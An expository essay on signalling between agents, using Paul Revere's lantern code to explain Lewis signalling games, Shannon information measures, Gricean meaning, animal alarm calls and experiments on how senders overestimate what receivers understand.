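# Signalling between agents: what the sender means to convey and what the receiver acts on

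## The sender, the signal and the receiver

Signalling happens when one agent, the sender, produces something that a second agent, the receiver, can observe and act on. The sender knows a fact that the receiver cannot see, and the receiver can learn it only through the signal. Bacteria release molecules that other bacteria respond to, vervet monkeys call when they spot a leopard, people talk, and software agents pass messages to one another. A signal is of much use to both sides only if what the sender conveys (or means to convey, if it is the kind of agent that means things) at least roughly matches what the receiver takes from the signal and acts on. Often the two match only in part, and since the late 1960s philosophers, economists and biologists have developed ways to describe the difference.

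The standard example is a lantern code from the American Revolution. In April 1775 a group of Boston rebels expected British troops to march inland but did not know which way they would leave the town. The rebels also feared that nobody would be able to get out of Boston with the news. Paul Revere, in *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary* (about 1798), recalled agreeing on a code with a Colonel Conant in Charlestown, across the Charles River: two lanterns in the steeple of the North Church if the British went out by water, one if by land. On the night of 18 April Revere asked a friend to make the signals. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Old North Church*, the sexton, Robert Newman, and a Captain John Pulling each carried a lantern up the tower.

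The sexton meant to convey a single fact with two possible values, and that night the value was "by water". On the other bank, Conant's party had to notice the lights, count them correctly, remember which number stood for which route and then act. They managed it, and according to the Old North Church's own history of the night, over thirty riders set off when they saw the lanterns. Revere got across the river after all, heard from Conant that the signals had been visible, and then told the company in person "what was Acting". The code had no signal for the rest of the news, such as the suspicion that the troops were after John Hancock and Samuel Adams.

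Many retellings make Revere the receiver of the lantern signal. Nikki Stewart, who runs the non-profit Old North Illuminated, told WBUR (2025) that this is the biggest misconception about the lanterns, and blamed Longfellow's 1860 poem for it. Revere knew before leaving Boston that the troops were preparing to cross the river, as Paul Revere House (2016) also points out. Philosophers have mostly followed Longfellow, treating the sexton as the sender and Revere as the receiver. The theory works the same whoever is on the far bank, as long as that person can see the steeple but not the troops.

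### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis used the lantern code to answer W. V. Quine, who had attacked the idea that words have their meanings by convention. People seem to need a language before they can agree on a convention, so it is hard to see how language could rest on one. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis gave a first, rough definition that does not mention agreement. A convention is a regularity in behaviour, in some recurring situation, that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow provided the others do. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. As in a signalling code, the two roles call for different behaviour, and each makes sense only because of the other.

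Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, set out the bare structure of the game that Lewis devised for such codes. The world is in one of several states, and neither agent has any say in which. The sender sees the state but can do nothing except produce a signal. The receiver sees only the signal, and chooses an act whose consequences fall on both of them. The *sender's rule* maps states to signals, and the *receiver's rule* maps signals to acts. Chaining the two gives a map from states to acts, and the payoffs depend on that: on what the receiver did, given how the world was. If σ is the sender's rule, ρ the receiver's rule and p(s) the probability of state s, then each agent's expected payoff is

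U(σ, ρ) = Σ p(s) · u(s, ρ(σ(s))),

where the sum runs over all the states and u(s, a) is that agent's payoff when the receiver does act a in state s. The signal itself appears nowhere in u. In the basic game signals cost nothing and have no meaning until the two rules give them one.

Sender and receiver have *common interest* to the degree that they prefer the same act in each state. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms 2008) uses the purest case, in which each state has exactly one right act, and both agents get 1 if the receiver does it and 0 if not. Lewis also assumed that both agents choose rationally and know a good deal about each other, but these assumptions turned out to be unnecessary. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount, Skyrms had shown in 1996 that natural selection can produce the same codes in organisms with little or no psychology, and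 trial-and-error learning can do so too.

A code stays in place when the two agents' rules form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent can get a better payoff by changing its own rule while the other's stays the same. The equilibrium is *strict* if any such change makes the agent who changes worse off. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

### Two states, two signals, two acts

The simplest version of the game, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) also uses as an introduction, has two states, two signals and two acts. The states are "by land" and "by water", which are equally likely. The signals are one lantern and two lanterns, and the receiver's acts are preparing for the land route and preparing for the water route. (The real code had a third option, an empty steeple, for a night when the troops stayed put.) The sender and the receiver each have four possible rules.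 Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, works out the payoffs for all sixteen pairs of rules. In terms of the lantern example, they are as follows.

| Sender's rule | One: land; two: water | One: water; two: land | Always land | Always water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by water | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two if by land, one if by water | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
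| Always one lantern | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two lanterns | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The historical code and the same code with the lanterns swapped are the only two of the sixteen pairs that earn a payoff of 1. Lewis called such pairs *signalling systems*, meaning pairs of rules that yield the right act in every state. Both are strict equilibria, since an agent who abandons either of them alone drops from 1 to ½ or 0. The payoffs don't favour either code, which is why Revere and Conant had to meet beforehand. If the sexton had used one code and Charlestown the other, both would have acted sensibly, but the defenders would have prepared for the wrong route every time.

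The table also includes equilibria in which nobody communicates. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern whatever the troops do, and the watcher in Charlestown prepares for the land route whatever hangs in the steeple. They are right half the time. Neither can do better by changing alone, because the watcher ignores the signal and the sexton sends the same one every night. This is a *pooling* equilibrium, one in which the sender uses the same signal for all states. The game has four, one for each combination of a constant signal and a constant act. None is strict, because an agent that changes its rule alone does no worse.

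### Counting in bits

Payoffs record how well the pair does. They do not record how much the lanterns convey, and for that the usual tool is the information theory of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician and engineer. Shannon measured uncertainty by *entropy*. For a state S with probabilities p(s),

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely routes give H(S) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely routes would give 2 bits.

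*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Between the state S and the signal M it is

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M),

where H(S | M) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the signal is known. Under the historical code the remaining entropy is zero, because two lanterns leave no doubt about the route. The signal therefore carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, a watcher who looks up is exactly as uncertain as before, and the signal carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The same sum can be done for the state and the receiver's act A, which gives I(S; A), the information about the state that has made its way into behaviour.

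| Sender's rule | Receiver's rule | I(S; M) | I(S; A) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by water | One: land; two: water | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| One if by land, two if by water | Always land | 1 bit | 0 bits | ½ |
| Always one lantern | One: land; two: water | 0 bits | 0 bits | ½ |
| One if by land, two if by water | One: water; two: land | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

An honest sexton paired with a watcher who always prepares for land is the clearest example of a gap between sender and receiver. The signal from the steeple carries all the relevant information, but the watcher doesn't act on it. If the sexton instead always sends the same signal to an attentive watcher, the payoff is also ½, this time because the signal carries no information. The payoff alone therefore cannot show which side is at fault.

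In the last line, where the codes are mismatched, the watcher is wrong every time. The act still carries a full bit about the state, since anyone who knew of the mismatch could work out the true route from the wrong preparations. Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together, regardless of which act is right, so it can be high on both sides even when the signalling fails completely.

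A signal can add less information when the receiver is less uncertain to begin with. If the British went by water nine times in ten, the entropy of the state would be about 0.47 bits, and a watcher who never looked at the steeple and always prepared for water would be right 90 per cent of the time. Skyrms observes that if the sender is uninformative in a case like this, the receiver can do no better than ignore the signal and bet on the most likely state.

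Shannon deliberately kept questions of meaning out of his theory. *A theory of interaction semantics* (Reich, 2020) quotes his remark that such questions are "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one point a message chosen at another. Planer and Godfrey-Smith think that Shannon's theory and Lewis's fit together because each explains what the other assumes. Shannon assumed a sender and a receiver and asked what kind of channel would let them communicate, while Lewis assumed a working channel and asked why anyone would send or listen.

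### Two kinds of information in one signal

In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) study how one agent's learned predictions can serve as signals to another. Citing Lewis's *Convention*, they distinguish two types of information in a signal: what the sender "intends to transmit" and what the receiver "perceives to act on". They call a signalling system maximal when nothing is lost between the two.

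Crediting Lewis is only partly right, because the closest distinction he drew is between signals that report and signals that direct. As Huttegger sets it out, a *signal-that* is indicative and reports that some state obtains, a *signal-to* is imperative and directs the receiver to do something, and a neutral signal can be read as either. Lewis told reports and directives apart by who has to deliberate. A signal is a report if only the receiver must think about what to do, and a directive if the sender does the thinking and the receiver just acts. For example, a doctor who prescribes a treatment without explaining the diagnosis is directing the patient.

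The test can be applied to some animal calls. Vervet monkeys that hear the snake alarm stand on their hind legs and look around. Huttegger suggests reading this call as a report, because the monkeys still have to decide what to do. The leopard alarm sends them straight up the nearest tree, which looks more like obeying an order. California ground squirrels have one call for predators on the ground and another for predators in the air, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a hawk that is still far off. The calls are inconsistent as names for kinds of predator, but they make good sense if the "ground" call is a report of a slow threat and the "air" call is a directive for responding to a fast one.

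These are interpretations of the game, however, and nothing in the basic game's states, signals, acts or payoffs favours one over the other. Two lanterns mean *that* the British are coming by water and also mean *to* prepare for the water route. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such signals as hybrids of assertion and directive, and notes that Lewis had already seen the problem. To separate the two kinds, Huttegger had to enlarge the game so that each agent also chooses whether to deliberate. In one state, the agents get a payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once, and in the other only if these roles are reversed. This raises the number of rules on each side from four to sixteen.

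The two distinctions are connected by where each half of a signal's meaning comes from. The "that" half comes from the sender's rule, traced back from the signal to the state that prompted it, and the "to" half comes from the receiver's rule, which links the signal to the act. Lewis was mainly interested in signalling systems, where the two halves always fit, because these systems could answer Quine. Outside such systems, the halves may not fit. If a sexton hangs two lanterns for water and a watcher treats two lanterns as a call to the land route, the signal reports one thing and directs another. Pilarski and colleagues describe these mismatches as much as they describe signalling systems, so their distinction is better seen as an extension of Lewis's game than as one Lewis had already drawn.

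The rules of Lewis's game cover states, signals and acts, but not intentions. Lewis took the agents' intentions and beliefs for granted when he set up the game, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith note. Senders usually signal what they intend to, but a sexton who miscounts the lanterns in the dark sends a signal he did not intend. The philosopher Paul Grice based his account of meaning on what the speaker intends. A receiver can also learn things the sender did not intend to convey. *Animal Communication* observes that animals learn things from rocks, or from watching another animal forage, although evolution has not shaped either to be a signal. Similarly, someone in Charlestown could have learned from the lanterns that Revere's friend was still at liberty, although that was not part of the code.

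### Where information is lost

Some information about the state can be lost before the sender emits a signal. In the extreme case, pooling, the sender uses the same signal for every state. Partial pooling, in which the sender uses one signal for some of the states and different signals for others, is probably more common. Suppose the British are equally likely to stay put, leave by land or leave by water, and the sexton hangs a single lantern if they leave by either route. The entropy of the state is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the signal carries about 0.92 of them. A watcher in Charlestown who sees a lantern knows that the troops are moving but has to guess the route. The watcher cannot recover the missing information, however careful he is, because a receiver whose only evidence is the signal can never have more information about the state than the signal carries. In symbols, I(S; A)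 ≤ I(S; M), where S is the state, M is the signal and A is the receiver's act.

The channel is the second place where information can be lost. The American Battlefield Trust reports that the two lanterns hung for less than a minute combined, so somebody had to look at the right moment and see both. Suppose that a watcher sees only one of two lanterns one time in ten, and never mistakes a single lantern for two. Two lights still show for certain that the British are coming by water, but one light now leaves a one-in-eleven chance that they are. The information conveyed falls from 1 bit to about 0.76, even though the sexton has followed the code. A watcher who goes by the code will act correctly 95 per cent of the time.

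It can be hard to tell whether a fault of this kind lies in the channel or with the sender. Skyrms analyses a game in which senders sometimes mistake the state, and notes that placing the errors in transmission instead would give essentially the same model. The distinction matters to anyone repairing the code, because brighter lanterns will not help if the sexton has misjudged the troops. Revere's letter describes a case in which the evidence doesn't settle where the fault lay. On the morning of the battle, an elderly man came from the tavern in Lexington with word that a man from Boston had said no British troops were coming. A rider soon arrived and reported the opposite. The man from Boston may have been mistaken or lying, or his words may have changed on the way from the tavern.

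Finally, the receiver may respond to only part of the information a signal carries. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine an alarm-call system in which senders call more loudly the more agitated they are, and louder calls roughly correlate with closer threats, but receivers respond only to whether there is a call. The loudness carries information about distance that doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the payoffs. If the right response is the same at every distance, receivers lose nothing by ignoring loudness. Skyrms treats discarding irrelevant information as part of what a good signalling system does, as when bacteria that act together only in large numbers disregard low levels of the signalling molecule. If receivers should flee a near threat but watch a distant one, ignoring loudness harms them each time it leads to the wrong response.

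## What a sender intends, and how senders misjudge what was understood

We can't tell how much of a message was lost without knowing what the sender meant to convey. This is easy with the lanterns, because Revere and Conant agreed on the code beforehand and Revere later wrote it down. It is harder with a frown, a monkey's alarm call or the output of a trained program, and philosophers disagree about whether a sender has to intend anything.

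### Grice's three conditions

Most accounts start from Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which separates two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles in the sense Grice called natural, so if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in the sense he called non-natural, and they still mean this if the conductor has miscounted and there are seats to spare. Only non-natural meaning allows a signal to be false, and it usually involves somebody who meant something by the signal.

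Grice reaches an account of non-natural meaning by rejecting simpler ones. Intending to give someone a belief is not enough. A murderer who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to believe that the other man did it, but neither the handkerchief nor the dropping of it means that the other man did it. The detective is not supposed to notice that anyone is trying to convince him. It is still not enough if the sender also intends the audience to recognise the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and presumably wants her to see that he wants this. He has shown her that John is dead without telling her, because the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions.

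What is missing is that recognising the intention has to do some of the work. The finished account has three conditions, which van Rooy, in *Evolution of conventional meaning and conversational principles*, sets out roughly as follows. To mean something by a signal, a sender must intend

1. the signal to produce a certain response in a receiver,
2. the receiver to recognise that intention, and
3. this recognition to be at least part of the receiver's reason for responding.

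Grice illustrates the third condition with a policeman who stops a car either by standing in its way or by waving at it. The driver can see what the policeman wants in both cases, but would brake for a man in the road whatever the man intended. The wave stops the car only if the driver takes it as a request to stop, so only the waving policeman means something by what he does.

Grice adds two restrictions. The first is that the response must be within the receiver's control. If a man blushed whenever he heard a special grunt and recognised that the grunter wanted him to blush, the grunt still would not mean anything, because the recognition would be a cause of the blush and not a reason for it. The second is that only the sender's primary intention counts. Someone who gives a man information to get him to do something means the information, and the hoped-for action is not part of the meaning.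 If the lanterns were a report, the sexton meant that the British were going by water. He also hoped that the riders would set off, but a watcher who understood the lights and did nothing would still have received everything he meant.

The three conditions turned out to be too weak. Van Rooy retells a counterexample by the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which a man wants a friend to think that a house has rats. The man lets a rat loose in the house, knowing that his friend is watching and that the friend thinks he hasn't noticed. He intends the friend to reason that this rat proves nothing, but that nobody would go to such trouble without good reason to think the house had rats. All three conditions hold, yet the man has not told his friend anything, because he is hiding part of what he intends. Schiffer proposed requiring that the sender's intention become common knowledge, so that both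 people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

### Lewis's argument that conventional signals qualify

Lewis argued that anyone who sends a signal following a convention normally means something by it in Grice's sense. Staudacher (2010) analyses this argument in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*. Applied to the lanterns, the argument is as follows.

The sexton knows that the troops are going by water, and hangs two lanterns. He wants Conant to prepare for the water route, and expects him to, since both of them follow the code. For Lewis, to intend a result is to want and expect it, so the first condition holds. Conant also knows the code, so when he sees two lights he will infer that the troops are going by water, and that the sexton wants him to prepare for that route and expects the lights to make him do so. The sexton can work this out, so he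 expects Conant to recognise his intention, as the second condition requires. The third condition requires the sexton to expect this recognition to help produce Conant's response, and not to think the response certain to follow without it. This seems to hold too, since two lights in a steeple give nobody a reason to prepare for troops unless he takes them for a signal.

Staudacher finds gaps in the argument. People can want and expect something without intending it. A runner may want and expect a rival to be annoyed by losing, without having run the race for that purpose. The second step also doesn't follow from a convention alone. The sender must reason well enough, expect the same of the receiver, and expect the receiver to think the sender rational. Lewis's definition of a convention includes none of these assumptions. Staudacher shows that the argument works once they are added, but thinks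 they describe people poorly, since people often act out of habit and sometimes irrationally. Van Rooy points out that the result doesn't hold in reverse, because people can mean things without any convention, as when someone draws a picture to let a husband know about his wife's affair.

Lewis's code links each signal to a single act by the receiver, but the words "It's raining" may lead one listener to stay at home and another to fetch a raincoat, while a third just remembers the last time he got soaked. Staudacher suggests counting the receiver's *understanding* as the response, and leaving open what the receiver then does. The sender and receiver would both need to want the message to be understood, but they could want quite different things to happen next. This fits Grice's point about primary intentions, and it distinguishes a receiver who misunderstands a signal from one who understands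 it but does something the sender did not want.

### Signalling without intentions

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in a pattern that shows other bees the distance and direction of the flowers. The code could have been different, and some evidence suggests that different species of honeybee do dance differently. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, nevertheless think the dance is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because a convention requires agents who could have followed another rule, and a bee may have little alternative but to dance as it does. Yet the dance matches the foragers' flight to the position of the flowers, just as the lanterns were supposed to match the defence to the route.

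Skyrms kept the matching between sender and receiver rules but dropped the agents' psychology. A pair of rules does well or badly because of its actual effects, whatever the agents would prefer if they had preferences. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add two processes that can also hold a code in place, alongside natural selection and trial-and-error learning: imitation of successful agents and rational choice. Both demand more thinking. In all four processes, senders signal as they do partly because of how receivers respond, and receivers respond as they do partly because of when senders signal. Intention explains the sender's behaviour only in rational choice, where the agent looks ahead to effects. In natural selection and trial-and-error learning, effects can shape behaviour only after they occur.

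This widens the theory a good deal. Simpson (2021), in *Essays on Communication*, observes that it is unclear what Lewis would have said about non-human signallers. But the wider theory explains less about single occasions. Grice made a similar complaint about an earlier theory, which explained meaning by the causes and effects that a sign tends to have. He objected that it covered only a sign's standard meaning, not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular day. If a sexton who knows the code hangs one lantern by mistake, his rule and its history show what one lantern normally conveys, but not that he meant to hang two.

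Grice's other objection to the causal theory is easier to answer. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are going to a dance, and onlookers tend to infer this, but wearing a tail coat does not *mean* that one is going to a dance. On the evolutionary view, the coat is not a signal of where its wearer is going, however reliable the inference, because the habit of wearing tail coats to dances persists for reasons other than what onlookers conclude.

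### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong (2021), in *Communication before communicative intentions*, defends a position between Grice's view that communication requires an elaborate intention and Skyrms's view that it does not require a mind. Armstrong accepts that communication between minds differs from the exchange of chemicals between bacteria, but denies that the difference lies in Grice's kind of intention.

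Armstrong's main case is the vervet monkey. Armstrong tests whether a system of communication involves minds by asking whether its messages can misrepresent the world, and whether the animals use them flexibly, according to what they expect and prefer. Vervet alarm calls meet both tests. If a monkey has given unreliable eagle calls, the others barely look up at its next one. A monkey that spots a predator keeps quiet unless it believes others are within earshot. But there is no compelling evidence that vervets can think about what other vervets think. A sender needs that ability to form an intention of Grice's kind, and a receiver needs it to recognise one. If vervets lack it, minds can communicate without such intentions.

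The second argument is about the order in which things evolved. Biologists and psychologists have suggested that our ancestors came to think about other minds because it helped them to hunt together, catch cheats, or teach. Armstrong notices that these explanations only work if our ancestors were already sharing what they knew, since selection cannot favour an improvement to an activity that nobody does yet. Armstrong grants that a solitary animal could in principle develop the ability for private reasoning, but thinks this very unlikely for a primate that depended so heavily on others.

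The first argument rests on a lack of evidence that vervets have a certain ability, and further experiments could find that evidence. A follower of Grice could also make the narrower claim that human language requires such intentions, which Armstrong leaves open. The second argument is harder to answer, though it assumes that the leading evolutionary explanations are roughly right. Together, the two arguments make it hard to hold that a sender must have Gricean intentions before it can have anything to convey.

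Armstrong's replacement is a version of Lewis's game played with states of mind. The sender's rule links what the sender represents to a signal, and the receiver's rule links the signal to what the receiver comes to represent. Communication occurs when both rules are in place because they make the two states of mind correspond. If one person waves to warn another of a bug near her face, and she takes the wave for a greeting, it has changed her state of mind but the communication has failed. Like Staudacher's proposal, Armstrong's puts understanding between the signal and the act, but does not require the receiver to think about the sender's intentions.

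### Signals, cues and coercion

Biologists mostly avoid the question of intention by asking which side has adapted to the other. In their 2003 book *Animal Signals*, John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on other organisms and works because the receivers' response has evolved too. Biologists use the term *cue* for cases where only the receiver has adapted, and *coercion* for cases where only the sender has.

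| | Receiver has adapted to respond | Receiver has not |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has adapted to produce the effect | Signal: a vervet's leopard call | Coercion: shoving a rival off a branch |
| Sender has not | Cue: an injured deer's limp, which shows a wolf an easy kill | Neither: a falling branch that startles a bird |

Biologists have evolution in mind, but the same table works for learned behaviour if "adapted" covers learning. It also fits Grice's examples fairly well. The policeman standing in the road is close to coercion, since drivers don't need to have learned to read him, while the wave is a signal. It makes no sense to ask what the sender of a cue was trying to convey, since the deer, for example, would be better off if the wolf learned nothing. Someone in Charlestown who gathered from the lanterns that Revere's friend was still free was reading a cue that happened to come with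 a signal.

Ethologists think that many threat displays started as cues and later became signals. An animal that is about to bite has to draw back its lips, and rivals that noticed this got away in time. Once rivals retreated at the sight of teeth, an animal could drive them away by baring its teeth without biting. Over such a history the sender comes to have something to convey, but this need not start in any particular generation.

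Biologists disagree about whether animal signals should be described as conveying information. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that natural selection favours senders that manipulate others to their own advantage, whether or not they pass on information. Michael Owren, Drew Rendall and Michael Ryan went further in 2010, proposing to define animal signals by their *influence* on receivers, without mentioning information. They cite sounds such as the screams of young primates, whose sudden onset and harshness act directly on a listener's nervous system, so that a listener can react without learning anything in particular from the scream.

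Other researchers, including Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, who had studied the vervets in the wild, replied that receivers' behaviour is hard to explain unless signals carry information. The monkeys' reaction to unreliable callers supports this view. If an eagle call worked only by startling listeners, it should work equally well whichever monkey gave it, but listeners take account of how reliable the caller has been.

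The two views are less opposed than they sound, because they describe different sides of the exchange. Senders gain from changing what receivers do, but receivers gain only if the signal tells them something useful, and they would eventually stop responding if it never did. The influence view is right that a particular sound can exploit a response that is useful in other situations. An animal that startles at sudden loud noises will sometimes startle needlessly, and a screaming infant can take advantage of that. In such cases the sender influences the receiver without conveying anything the receiver could misunderstand.

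### What a machine can intend

When the sender is a machine, "what the sender intends" can mean at least three things, and these meanings can differ. Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to flash a blue light before it reverses, and during training it also learns to flash before sharp left turns.

The light's *designed purpose* is to show that the robot is about to reverse. The *statistical link* in the robot's policy (the learned rule that maps its situation to its behaviour) is between the flash and either reversing or turning left. The robot also has a *represented goal* of making other robots stop if its software predicts how they will react and picks the flash because it should make them stop. A simple learned controller makes no such prediction. If a second robot has learned to expect a reversal whenever it sees the light, it reads every flash correctly by the designers' standard,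 and the first robot is at fault when it turns left. Judged against the policy, the second robot is mistaken to expect only a reversal.

Each of these senses has a weakness. An observer can measure the statistical link from outside, but by that standard nothing the sender does regularly can count as an error. The designer's purpose provides a standard for errors, but only where the designers chose the code. If two programs develop a code in training, nobody has decided what each signal is for. Grice noticed a mild form of this problem with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that a red light meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it "very unnatural" to say that somebody at the town corporation had meant this by the light's turning red.

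A represented goal is the closest to an intention in Grice's sense, and the hardest to establish. If a program writes out a plan before it sends a message, the plan is some evidence of such a goal. Grice thought that an explicit plan is strong but not conclusive evidence of what a human speaker means, because a speaker who announces that he will use a familiar expression in a new way may slip back into using it the old way.

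### How well people judge what got through

Grice's sender has to think the receiver might recognise the intention, and Lewis's sender expects the receiver to recognise it. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of such expectations by having people send messages and estimate how many were understood, and the estimates are usually too high.

The best-known experiment comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford University. Newton asked some participants to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table, and others to name the songs. The tappers predicted that listeners would get about half of them right, but listeners identified only 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5 per cent. The usual explanation is that tappers cannot help hearing the tune in their heads, and so find it hard to imagine hearing the taps without it. The result is striking partly because tapping removes the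 melody and the words, which are most of what distinguishes one song from another, and because few people have any experience of how well tapping conveys a song.

In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly gave speakers ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man may have the gun. Each speaker learned which meaning to convey and said the sentence aloud to a listener, who then picked a meaning. Speakers thought they had conveyed the right meaning 72 per cent of the time, but listeners understood it only 61 per cent of the time. When the listener had misunderstood, the speaker thought they had been understood in 46 per cent of cases. When the listener had understood, the speaker thought they had been misunderstood in only 12 per cent.

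Speakers seem to overestimate how well they are understood partly because they put too much faith in their own efforts to make the meaning clear, such as a pause or a stressed word. Knowing the intended meaning does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers who knew which meaning the speakers intended, and these overhearers did not consistently overestimate how well the speakers had conveyed it.

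E-mail lacks even those aids. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had people convey sarcastic or serious statements, some by e-mail and some by voice. Receivers had to say whether each statement was sarcastic or serious, so guessing would be right half the time.

| | Senders' prediction | Receivers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | about 78% | about 73% |
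| E-mail | about 78% | about 56% |

Senders expected to do equally well by voice and by e-mail, but receivers of e-mail did barely better than chance. The difference is proportionally larger when measured in bits. If the tone is equally likely to be sarcastic or serious and receivers mistake each for the other equally often, the 73 per cent accuracy for voice means that receivers recovered about 0.16 of a possible one bit, and the 56 per cent for e-mail means about 0.01. Receivers were overconfident too, believing that they had read the tone correctly about nine times in ten. In a further experiment, Kruger and colleagues asked senders to read their statements aloud in the opposite tone to the one intended, which reduced the senders' overconfidence. This suggests that senders normally "hear" their own tone in the words and assume that the reader will too.

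Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern, with some qualifications. In 2008 Nicolas Fay and colleagues also found that speakers overestimated how well they were understood, but less so if they feared being judged badly. In 2022 Becky Ka Ying Lau, Keysar and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which Mandarin speakers addressed Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers overestimated how much the Americans understood, even after the experimenters had told them that their listeners did not speak the language, and the Americans also overestimated their own understanding.

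These studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary conversation. The experimenters chose the songs and the ambiguous sentences, whereas people who choose their own words can often avoid an ambiguity they notice. The senders also had to judge their success without hearing back from the receiver. In conversation, a listener can frown, ask a question or give an answer that makes no sense, and the speaker can try again. The findings apply most directly to one-way signals, such as an e-mail that gets no reply.

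## Measuring what is sent and what is acted on

Newton's listeners named 3 of the 120 songs tapped to them, but that score does not show why they missed the rest. The taps may have carried too little information to identify a song, or they may have carried enough and the listeners could not use it. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring both how closely the signals (taps) are related to the states (songs) and how closely the acts (guesses) are related to the signals.

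### What a single signal carries

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far the signal changes probabilities. If P(s) is the probability of a state, and P(s | m) is its probability given that the sender has produced signal m, the information that m carries about s is

log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. If the signal rules the state out, Skyrms sets the result to minus infinity. The list of these numbers, one for each state, is the signal's *informational content*.

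Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, imagines a monkey's alarm call in a world with four states: an eagle nearby, a leopard, a snake, or none of these. The call might have the content

⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩.

If the four states are initially equally likely, this call raises the probability of an eagle from 25 to 50 per cent and that of a leopard to 30, and lowers the other two to 10 each. A listener learns something about all four states but still can't be certain which one holds.

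To get the total quantity of information in the call, we average the entries, weighting each by the new probability of its state:

D(m) = Σ P(s | m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Here it compares the probabilities after the signal with those before it. For the alarm call it is about 0.31 bits, while a call that identified one of the four states for certain would carry 2 bits. Averaging D(m) over all the signals, weighted by how often the sender uses each, gives the mutual information I(S; M) between states and signals.

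Skyrms treats acts in the same way. A signal m carries log₂ [P(a | m) / P(a)] bits of information about an act a, and these values form a second vector, with one entry for each act. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) says the vector for states gives the information as the sender interprets it, and the vector for acts gives it as the receiver does. The vector for states depends only on the sender's rule and how common the states are, so the receiver's behaviour doesn't affect it. The two vectors come close to Pilarski and colleagues' distinction between what a sender means to transmit and what a receiver acts on, but their definitions don't involve intentions.

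The formula's result can depend on whose probabilities go into it. Skyrms uses objective frequencies, which an observer could find by recording each night's lanterns and troop movements. Freeborn uses an agent's degrees of belief in the same formula. If a watcher has the code backwards, seeing two lanterns makes the watcher more confident of the land route, although the observer's record shows that the water route has become more probable. The rest of this section uses frequencies.

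### Why information can only shrink on the way

I(S; M) describes the sender's half of an exchange, I(M; A) the receiver's half, and I(S; A) the whole. I(M; A) is the information between signal and act, and it shows how closely the receiver's behaviour follows the signals. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats the sender and receiver as joint managers of a single channel that turns states into acts, and I(S; A) is the rate of that channel.

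The rule that I(S; A) cannot exceed I(S; M) has a short proof. It counts the information that the signal and the act together carry about the state, in two different orders:

I(S; M) + I(S; A | M) = I(S; A) + I(S; M | A).

The left side is the information the signal gives about the state, plus whatever the act adds for someone who already knows the signal. The right side is the information the act gives about the state, plus whatever the signal adds for someone who already knows the act. The receiver sees only the signal, so the act adds nothing about the state once the signal is known, and I(S; A | M) is zero. The last term, I(S; M | A), cannot be negative, so I(S; A) is at most I(S; M). Exchanging S and A in the equation shows that I(S; A) is also at most I(M; A). Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

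The receiver's acts can carry much less information about the state of the world than the signals do, and much less than the acts carry about the signals. Suppose that the British are equally likely to go by land or by water, and that the sexton follows the code of one lantern for land and two for water, but picks red or clear glass at random. A watcher in Charlestown prepares for land when the glass is red and for water when it is clear. The lanterns carry 1 bit about the route, and the watcher's acts carry 1 bit about the lanterns. But the acts carry no information about the route, because the watcher responds only to the colour of the glass, which is unrelated to the route. We therefore have to check that the receiver responds to the feature of the signal that carries the sender's information, as well as checking that the sender is informative and the receiver is responsive.

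The limit also applies to longer chains of signals. If people pass along the news "by land" or "by water", and each person reverses it one time in ten, the first listener receives about 0.53 bits of information about the original message, the second 0.32 and the third 0.20. Later listeners cannot recover the lost information. Skyrms notes that an intermediary may translate the signal into another code instead of repeating it. A one-to-one translation loses nothing if the next receiver knows the second code.

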